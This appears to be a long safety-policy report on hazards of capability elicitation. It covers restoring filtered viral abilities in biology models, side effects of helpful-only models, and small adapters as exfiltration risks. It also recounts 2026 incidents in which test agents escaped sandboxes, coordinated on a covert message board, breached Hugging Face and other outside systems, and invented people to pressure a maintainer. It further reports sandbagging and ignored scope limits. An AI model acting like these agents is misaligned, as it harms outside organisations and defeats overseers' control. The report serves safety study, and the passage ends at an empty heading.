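Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers often leave out data on dangerous viruses, which makes these models useful for studying what further training can add. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, but its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. This made Evo 2 worse at predicting human viruses.

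Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could restore the ability that Evo 2's developers had tried to exclude. According to GovAI, they trained the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and recovered part of that ability. Maiwald and colleagues point out that there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. The experiment therefore shows that training improved the model, but not how much of the lost ability came back.

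*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that a genome model could also generalise beyond the viruses in its new training data. In two experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a group of related viruses but left out one species. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one H100 chip, the model predicted the missing species' sequences about as well as it predicted a comparison set.

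Maiwald and colleagues made the comparison that the Evo 2 work lacked by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. They tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein and predict the effects of mutations. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse on those proteins, especially the larger models, but left them about as good on others. The filtered models' predictions of the effects of viral mutations improved with model size only about 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models' did.

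Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding the protein data, because most of it is public. They stress that their tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

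In this case, training added a real ability, but the trained copy would have a low marginal hazard for anyone able to do the same training with public data. Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, likewise say that attackers can easily get around the exclusion of viral genomes, because viral data is abundant. Whether training unlocks an ability or adds one therefore doesn't settle how hazardous a variant is. A helpful-only copy of a closed model can be very hazardous even if its makers added no abilities, while a biology model with new skills may be only slightly more hazardous than what attackers could make themselves.

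*The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when datasets are proprietary or under state control, outsiders can't easily judge what a model trained on them could do. Someone who stole a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished results might also gain some of the value of those results without seeing them. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to predict it well, which is a reason to control such data. The genome model that generalised to a missing species had trained on close relatives of that species. These results suggest that withholding data on a single species would achieve little, while withholding a whole family might work better.

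Expert data doesn't always make a variant more hazardous. With gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from other steps. Testers can measure how much expert data contributes by scoring the model before and after training on it. If it adds little, they could delete the version trained on it and keep a less hazardous one that scores nearly the same.

### Side effects of removing refusals

Testers often assume that a model stripped of its refusals is otherwise the same as the original. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested this assumption on security work. They paired each of four official open-weight models with a copy that someone else had modified to refuse less. All the models attempted each of 30 small tasks five times in a closed test environment. The tasks included finding a flaw in a program, showing that an attacker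 could trigger it, and checking that a repair worked.

| Model pair | Success of the official model | Success of the less restricted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusals don't explain the results for Google's Gemma models, although the results look like unlocking. The larger official Gemma model never refused a task. Both less restricted Gemma copies also did better at ordinary programming, which suggests the modifications changed something more general. The modified Llama model had tool failures in 124 of its 150 attempts, compared with 35 for the official model. The difference between the two Qwen models was small enough to be due to chance.

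No model in the study demonstrated a flaw or verified a repair, the hardest kinds of task. Success rates were so low that the experiment reveals little about how refusals affect a highly capable model. It does show that testers can't assume a copy with its refusals removed is at least as strong as the original. David and Gervais also caution that the copies are imperfect comparisons, because whoever made them may have changed more than the refusals.

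Removing refusals can affect a model's behaviour as well as its skill. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time on a test, before any other fine-tuning. Misaligned answers are those that show harmful aims or values the developers did not intend. Further training on some harmless data raised the rate to up to three times that level. The researchers didn't know whether other models would respond the same way. This matters for elicitation because testers often work in the same order, removing the refusals and then training the model on a subject.

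In 2026, researchers looked for such side effects in five existing helpful-only models, three of them versions of Anthropic's Claude and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. One of the Qwen models, Jinx, often suggested dangerous or criminal acts and sometimes wrote that it wanted to dominate the world. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 had milder and less frequent problems. Usually, it wrote that it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the five models agreed with users who described delusions, and most kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse.

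Some of these problems could also lead testers to underestimate what a model can do. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 was more likely than the ordinary version to deliberately do badly on simple arithmetic when a high score would threaten a goal it had.

To find the cause, the researchers trained their own helpful-only models. Many of the same problems appeared when they simply rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The same amount of training on harmless examples did not produce serious misalignment, so the content of the training seems to have mattered more than the training itself.

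They then wrote a description of a consistent helpful-only character and trained models to answer questions in keeping with it. They also trained some of the models on invented documents about that character. All of these models still complied with harmful requests, but they showed less misalignment and were more willing to refuse when a system prompt told them to. But they continued to agree with deluded users, and those trained on the invented documents sandbagged more often on the arithmetic test. Testers can therefore reduce some side effects of helpful-only training, but they need to check each new version for sandbagging before they trust its scores.

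These changes in behaviour also create a risk that the marginal hazard formula omits. The formula counts only the harm that someone could do after obtaining a variant, but a model with harmful aims could itself do damage during a test if its makers connected it to tools.

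## Harm done by models tested with their safeguards off

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, though no one had told them to. OpenAI had switched off some of the protections it uses in its products so that it could measure the most the models could do. Neither model was helpful-only, and the evidence suggests they were trying to pass the test rather than cause damage.

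Testers can alter a model's weights, or only its configuration, meaning the classifiers, system prompt, tools and computing budget around it. Altered weights remain a hazard after the test because someone could still copy the file, whereas an altered configuration is mostly a hazard during the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, a model must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers so that the result reflects a model's full ability. Those classifiers are meant to block high-risk cyber activity, so they would probably have blocked much of the test. OpenAI relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet.

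On 8 July, agents got past the network controls and reached the internet. They also used a shared internal service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

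The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but Wijk and colleagues don't say how many ran each model, so the research model may have dominated the attack partly because OpenAI was running more copies of it.

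The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

In July, OpenAI said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a shortcut to the answers, but after reading the ExploitGym paper they concluded that the scorer would reject any answer obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the shortcut answer. The attack therefore could not have improved the agents' scores, and passing the test was weak evidence that a model could exploit the specified flaw.

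### What OpenAI had changed

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", but did not say how it had reduced them. It may have meant only that it switched off the classifiers, because a blocked request looks much like a refusal. Further training would also reduce refusals, but it would change the models' weights.

The evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol ran in an altered configuration. Wijk and colleagues say that it was not a helpful-only model and that OpenAI had intentionally turned off its cyber classifiers. It also ran without the system prompts OpenAI uses in its products and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

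The research model ran without these protections too, but its weights differed from those of any product. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it, and shut it down and locked away its weights after the attack. Wijk and colleagues understood that it was neither helpful-only nor built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, though OpenAI removed some details of its training from their account. Its unusual weights therefore seem to have come from ordinary research rather than preparation for this test. As far as anyone has reported, no helpful-only model took part in the attack, so guarding those models more closely would not have prevented it.

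### Large budgets and unsolved tasks

Extra computing time can make a test more dangerous while it runs. To find the models' maximum ability, OpenAI gave agents a range of computing budgets, some far larger than its products allow, and some agents ran for days. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort were the main drivers of the incident. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This may be partly because an agent that runs for three days has more chances to find a message board than one that runs for an hour.

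Many agents also had tasks they could not complete. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

Some of the unsolved tasks may still have had a solution. But Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. That is well above the 22 per cent of tasks left unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models had passed some of those tasks in another way.

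Testers could remove every task that no model has solved, which would probably give agents less reason to look for a way around the test. But a stronger model might first show a new ability on those tasks. To keep the useful ones, testers would have to work out which can be solved, which can be hard even for the people who wrote them. Testers could also give an agent credit for reporting that a task looks impossible. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

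### How far the missing safeguards explain the attack

OpenAI's later experiments provide the best evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the system prompt and surrounding software from one of OpenAI's products than with the simpler prompts it normally uses to evaluate research models.

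OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. It calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its coding tool, in another, and doesn't say which model it tested. It had stopped running the main research model by 25 July, so the result may come from a model that played little or no part in the attack. Even with the same reduction, about seven of the 700 agents would still have joined the attack. That might have been enough, because one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

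OpenAI also ran auto-review on some of the agents' records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Wijk and colleagues think the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the investigation did not cover whether they would have prevented the attack.

Some of these safeguards would have interfered with the test more than others. Classifiers that block hacking would also block work on ExploitGym. But a system prompt that tells an agent to stay within bounds, or a reviewer that stops it from attacking outside systems, could in principle stay on while the agent works on its assigned target. OpenAI hasn't reported whether the production system prompt lowered scores on the tasks. If it didn't, OpenAI could have kept the prompt and learned just as much.

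A system prompt may give less protection when testers have also altered the weights, since helpful-only models often ignore system prompt instructions to refuse. Testing such a model could be more dangerous than the test OpenAI ran, even with the same tools and budget.

However, most of the agents OpenAI launched ran without safeguards and never joined the attack, so the missing safeguards can't be the whole explanation. Finding the message board seems to have made a large difference. Of 533 agents active on it around the time of the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. These agents were not typical, since many had found the board while looking for a way around an impossible task. But the transcripts show agents dropping other work to join once they had read about the attack.

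The agents had been instructed in their prompts to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

Some of this behaviour had already appeared in May, when agents in OpenAI's training runs were leaving notes for one another and finding unauthorised ways onto the internet. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research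 model. Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply. A production system prompt might have suppressed these habits during the test, but it would not have removed them.

OpenAI also missed several chances to contain the agents. An internal team saw message board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

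Better containment or monitoring might therefore have prevented this attack even with the classifiers off. However, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The missing safeguards probably made the attack much more likely, but the attack also depended on habits learned in training, impossible tasks and a sandbox that failed.

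### Other tests in 2026

Later in July, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also acted against outside targets, but without escaping from a sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers so that the test would reflect what a capable attacker could do. AISI reports no changes to the models' weights, so this appears to be another case of altered configuration.

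In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project, then invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

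Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way, because most of the actions were part of a single line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The AISI incident shows that agents can act against outside targets without a failed sandbox or an unreleased research model. As in OpenAI's test, the classifiers were off and some tasks looked impossible. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it had not been clear that models with safety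 training needed such instructions. It now plans to monitor tests as they run, check that the intended solution works, and allow internet access only for a specific reason.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and another independent testing organisation disclosed new cases of such behaviour on the same day, and that some attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded.

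Anthropic had disclosed a few days earlier that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Misconfiguration is a fault in how testers set up the environment, so it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic had also altered the models' weights.

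## Adapters and weight differences as small, portable artifacts

File size partly determines how easily someone could copy a variant after a test. A leading model can fill a terabyte or more, and developers rely on that size to slow theft. But testers can store their changes in a separate file, called an adapter, which may be more than a thousand times smaller than the model.

### How low-rank adaptation works

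Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. *LoRA* (2021) proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrices alone and trains a small correction to each one. It replaces a matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*.

Here *W* is one of the original matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and *W*′ is the matrix that the adapted model uses. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, so their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*. The rank, *r*, is a small whole number that the developer chooses in advance, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *B* usually starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins.

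The saving comes from the thin shapes of *B* and *A*. A multiplication table from 1 to 12 has 144 entries, but anyone can rebuild it from two lists of 12 numbers. At rank 1, *B* and *A* are two such lists and *BA* is the table they produce. At rank *r*, *BA* is the sum of *r* such tables. Storing *W* takes *d* × *k* numbers, while storing *B* and *A* takes *r* × (*d* + *k*). But a low-rank correction can't represent every possible change to *W*.

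After training, a developer can add the correction to *W* permanently and save a full-size model, or keep the adapter as a separate file. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* notes that separate adapters are quick to load and to move between machines, and that one server can hold many of them in memory alongside a single copy of the original model.

### The size of an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model

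A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in that model would have 67.1 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix would have 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters, 1/256 as many.

If the model has 80 layers and the adapter covers two such matrices in each, the adapter has 41.9 million parameters and takes up about 84 MB. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the adapter would take about 7 seconds to send and the full model about 3.1 hours.

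The adapter in this example is at the small end of the range. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters covering only the attention matrices, which help the model relate words to one another, did worse than adapters covering the other large matrices in each layer, even when both kinds had about the same number of parameters. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, an adapter covering all the matrices had about 3 million parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, which would take up about 6 MB and 1.4 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Even if the adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model were ten times larger than in the example, it would take only 67 seconds to send.

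### How closely adapters match full fine-tuning

A small adapter file is a concern because it can capture much of what full fine-tuning teaches a model. *LoRA* reported in 2021 that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on four language models, including GPT-3, where they cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods more systematically, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and adapter ranks from 1 to 512.

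In supervised fine-tuning, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. They fell behind when the dataset contained more information than the adapter could store, and low-rank adapters reached that limit sooner. In some cases, adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning when training used large batches of examples.

In reinforcement learning, adapters matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the training provides. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. If the model learns only whether each attempt succeeded, which is one bit, the whole run provides about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had almost ten times that many parameters.

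These reinforcement learning experiments used maths problems and models of about 8 billion parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about training a much larger model in biology or cyberattack. If the result carries over, a file of a few megabytes could hold most of what testers gain from reinforcement learning. New factual knowledge may need a larger file. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, and a small adapter might run out of capacity before it absorbed that much data.

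Training an adapter also takes less hardware and computation than full fine-tuning. According to Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, while training an adapter needs only slightly more than running it. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the lab's results, puts the computation for adapter training at about 67 per cent of that for full fine-tuning. An attacker with modest hardware may therefore get closer to a model's maximum capability than the requirements of full fine-tuning suggest. Testers who use adapters still have to test the resulting model on a wide range of tasks, because an adapter and a full fine-tune with the same score on the training task can behave differently on others.

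Removing refusals can take even less storage. In many open-weight models, refusal depends on very few directions, which are patterns across the numbers that the model passes from one layer to the next. In a model that passes 8,192 numbers between layers, one direction is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. The change can be this small because the knowledge it unlocks is already in the base model. This fits the earlier finding of Dombrowski and colleagues that suppressing refusals left a model's knowledge almost unchanged.

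### Storing a full fine-tune as a difference

Full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights, *W*′, but testers can subtract the original weights, *W*, and store only the difference, *W*′ − *W*. Anyone with the original model can add the difference back to recover the variant.

Uncompressed, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's has as many numbers as the model. But fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so the difference is often much easier to compress than the weights. If a compression method kept one bit per parameter, the difference for a 70-billion-parameter model would be 8.75 GB and would take about 12 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. The recovered variant would be a close but inexact copy. Another option is to approximate the difference with two thin matrices, which turns a full fine-tune into an adapter.

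Complete models can also be made smaller. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16-fold with little loss of ability, and found signs that larger models may compress even better. A full model's size therefore protects it less than it seems to, though the compressed version would still be about 100 times larger than the adapter in the example.

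### Limits on outgoing data

Developers can make theft harder by capping how much data leaves the machines that hold a model. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt proposed a cap low enough that attackers who had taken over the servers still couldn't send out the weights, but high enough for the servers to keep answering customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB. But 10 GB is enough for 119 copies of the 84 MB adapter.

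Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave a secure system. Because the weights are so large, moving them creates unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. An 84 MB transfer would be much harder to notice. Some of Anthropic's other controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to weights, don't depend on size and could protect an adapter equally well.

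One option in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), at the security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, is to let authorised researchers run any code on the weights but cap the total output, for example at less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. RAND's examples include a server that sends out no more than 400 KB an hour and a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher. RAND had in mind models of a terabyte or more. The table applies the hourly limit to the 70-billion-parameter example and assumes the 16-fold compression would work at that size.

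| File | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | 40 years |
| Full model, compressed 16-fold | 8.75 GB | 12 minutes | 2.5 years |
| Rank-16 adapter | 84 MB | 7 seconds | 9 days |

The hourly limit makes stealing the full model impractical but delays theft of the adapter by little more than a week. A researcher could send out the adapter using about 8 per cent of the monthly quota.

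The example adapter is only 0.06 per cent of the size of its model, but it contains everything the testers added. RAND doubted that small portions of a model's weights, such as 1 per cent, would be useful to a thief, though it said that this could change. That doubt is reasonable for a fragment of the original weights, but less so for an adapter. RAND also warned that limiting output might stop working if much smaller models gained dangerous capabilities. Some of the security experts it interviewed thought such limits incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

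A cap on outgoing data low enough to stop an adapter would be hard to impose on servers that customers use. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 30 KB. The adapter is as large as a day's text for 2,800 such users, and a popular service has many millions of users. Rinberg and colleagues show that developers can compress outgoing text heavily, which would allow a tighter cap. But even if compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the adapter would equal a day's text for only 28,000 users.

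Rinberg and colleagues also suggest a much stricter arrangement, in which the strongest model sends out only yes-or-no answers and a weaker model writes the reply. At ten answers per question, sending out 84 MB would take about 67 million questions. But the arrangement also hides most of the stronger model's ability. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions. On those that only stronger models could answer, the weaker model corrected 7.9 per cent of its mistakes with the strongest model's answers, and 6.5 per cent when it answered its own questions.

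Testers could also keep all text inside the restricted system and send out only scores. If an automated scorer ran there, a pass or fail on each of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym would come to 898 bits. Testers would still need to read transcripts to tell real failures from spurious ones, but they could do that on an isolated network. RAND describes one in which engineers work freely with the weights, in a room with no outside connections and no electronic devices going in or out. Such a room protects an adapter as well as it protects a full model, because even an adapter's 42 million numbers are too many to memorise.

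RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the technical know-how that improves AI systems, which is even harder to contain than an adapter. A person can pass some of it on in a brief conversation or pick it up from a screen. A developer can encrypt and track an adapter because it is a single file.

Brown and colleagues also tested a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records the time and origin of a copy. It survived further fine-tuning, but they did not test it against attempts to remove it. An adapter shared on its own would not contain a mark placed in the original weights, so a developer would have to mark the adapter separately.

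### Why an adapter depends on its base model

An adapter works only with its base model, the model whose weights it adjusts, so it is most hazardous when the base model is public or someone has already stolen it.

When the base model is public, an attacker needs only the adapter to assemble the variant, because they can download the rest. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public, but this doesn't apply to an adapter that testers trained on scarce expert data. An adapter that only removes refusals gives an attacker much less.

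If the base model is closed, a thief needs both the base and the adapter to get a working variant. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the adapter and a 2 per cent chance of stealing the base. If the two thefts were independent, its chance of getting both would be 0.1 per cent. But if both files were on the same system, a break-in that reached one might reach the other, and the chance could be as high as 2 per cent. For a thief who already had the base, the adapter would matter mainly if it added skills.

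The protection from a closed base can also end. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A developer might also publish an old model's weights. In either case, anyone who had kept an adapter for that model would have a working variant.

An intruder or employee who can switch on an adapter where the base model already runs can use the fine-tuned model without stealing the adapter or the base model. Limits on outgoing data would do little to stop this, because the weights never leave the system.

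Adapters are already a common way to share changes to AI models. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of high-quality adapters are public on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. The tools for attaching them are therefore widely available, and using an adapter takes much less skill than training one.

An adapter may also have effects beyond the subject of its training data. Rinberg and colleagues trained ten adapters on different topics for the same base model and measured how well each helped the model compress text. The base model alone compressed text to 18 per cent of its original size, compared with 9 per cent using the adapter for the right topic and an average of 13 per cent using adapters for the wrong topics. The topics had a lot in common because all the text came from chatbot conversations. Rinberg and colleagues expect the wrong adapters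 to help less, or even make compression worse, on more varied text.

Moving an adapter to a different base is harder. The matrices must have the right shapes, and the corrections must suit the weights they modify. An adapter will often work, though sometimes less well, on a model closely related to its base, such as another fine-tuned version of the same model. It will usually fail on an unrelated model, even if the matrices fit. Someone who wanted to give a different model the same skill would generally do better to train it on the data that testers used for the adapter.

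## Training data, test materials and outputs left behind by elicitation

After testers delete a variant's weights, they may still have its training data, test materials and outputs. Someone who obtained these could make a similar variant or, in some cases, do harm without one.

Curated training sets are the easiest materials to use to recreate a variant, because anyone with a suitable model and the skill to fine-tune it can train on them directly. Training environments and their scoring programs are the next easiest, but a model trained with them has to find its own solutions. Question banks with marking guides show what a good answer contains, but someone still has to write the answers. Transcripts of successful dangerous answers supply some of these, often with mistakes. Working exploits (programs that break into a system through a flaw) and designs for dangerous molecules help least in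 recreating a variant, but they may be the most dangerous materials because an attacker can use them without any model.

Training data can also remain useful after the model it was collected for has been replaced. An adapter works only with its base model or a close relative, but a dataset can be used to train later, stronger models. During the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues applied the data mixture that had removed gpt-oss's refusals to a second model, o4-mini.

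The files are also small. A training set of 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, each 2,000 characters long, would take up about 20 MB, roughly a quarter of the 84 MB adapter in the earlier example. If a secure system limited outgoing data to 400 KB an hour, copying the set out could take about two days.

### What OpenAI assembled for gpt-oss

The table lists what Wallace and colleagues trained the biology version of gpt-oss on, as an example of how varied this material can be. The last column gives an estimate of how useful each item would be to a thief, given what is already public.

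| Material | Origin | Likely gain to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets of biology and chemistry questions and tasks, including parts of GPQA and WMDP | Public | Almost none |
| Questions on organic chemistry, a biology translation set, and a set on hands-on laboratory knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI's internal collections | Expert material that is hard to gather |
| Laboratory protocols with deliberate errors | o3, working from protocols on the internet | Some saved work |
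| Web-browsing tasks | The training data for Deep Research, OpenAI's online research tool | A model that searches better in any subject |
| Examples that train a model not to refuse | OpenAI | Little, because others have already published uncensored models |

Wallace and colleagues argue that their results help to set an upper bound on how much gpt-oss could assist a novice, because a novice would probably lack the expertise to build some of these datasets. This holds only if the novice does not have the finished datasets. Someone who stole them would need to know how to train a model, but not the biology required to write the questions.

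The expert data may still not be worth the effort that went into it, since most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from other steps. The team took the practice challenges for the cyber version from public hacking competitions, so a thief would gain little more than knowledge of which challenges the team selected.

In explaining what they chose to disclose, Wallace and colleagues say they describe the training only at a high level and do not release the fine-tuned weights. They do not say there what will happen to the datasets, some of which could remain useful for longer than the weights.

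### Training environments and answer rubrics

A reinforcement learning environment combines a task, the tools for attempting it and a program that scores the result. The program only has to detect success, so a model can learn to do things that the testers don't know how to do. Someone who stole the environment and had a stronger base model than the testers might use it to produce a stronger variant than the one the testers deleted. But reinforcement learning usually takes more computing power and skill than training a model to imitate worked examples.

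Hacking challenges are easy to score automatically, but written laboratory plans are much harder because no simple program can tell whether a plan would work. Testers therefore often write a rubric listing what a good answer should include, and have another AI model or a program mark answers against it. Automatic marking makes a question bank usable for training as well as testing.

A rubric can also be hazardous to read. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used rubrics for chemical weapons questions that listed technical details recurring in a helpful-only Claude model's answers. The rubrics would preserve some of that model's knowledge even if the model were deleted. They would be poorly suited to training another model, however, because they caught only 10.5 per cent of the mistakes that the researchers had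 a model insert into good answers. A model trained to score well on such a rubric might learn to mention the right details without producing a procedure that worked.

### Question banks and the cost of secrecy

People who write dangerous-capability tests have to decide how much to publish. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make a test that was safe to publish in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A version with 4,157 questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 a question.

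The team asked experts to flag sensitive questions and immediately excluded any they flagged. Most concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess whether publication would comply with American export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information. The team also left some areas of biology out of the test because it judged that even listing them publicly would be unwise.

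Li and colleagues kept 122 sensitive biology questions that they had removed from their public test, and used them as a private test to check the public one. Two open-weight models scored about the same on both sets, both before and after the team trained them to forget hazardous material. This supports using the public questions as a substitute for the private ones. Repeating the check requires access to the private questions, so it would be impossible if the team had destroyed them.

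Publishing a test can make its scores less reliable, even when every question is harmless. OpenAI included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the training data for a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss, so a high WMDP score from that variant could have come from memorizing the questions. Testers keep some harmless questions private to prevent this, and OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from unpublished procedures.

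Secrecy makes results harder to check. Li and colleagues argue that private tests hold back research on measuring and reducing misuse. OpenAI and SecureBio used four of SecureBio's restricted tests on gpt-oss, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and advanced biology. They did not test two of the rival open-weight models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, because those came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. Any researcher could have run the missing models if the tests were public, but outsiders have to ask for access or wait for SecureBio to do it. They also can't check the tests for badly worded questions or errors in the answer key.

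Test makers can reduce this problem without publishing the dangerous material. They can describe how they wrote and checked the questions, release harmless samples, report how human experts scored, and let a second organisation repeat the test. Readers still can't check a surprising result on a particular question.

### Transcripts as training data

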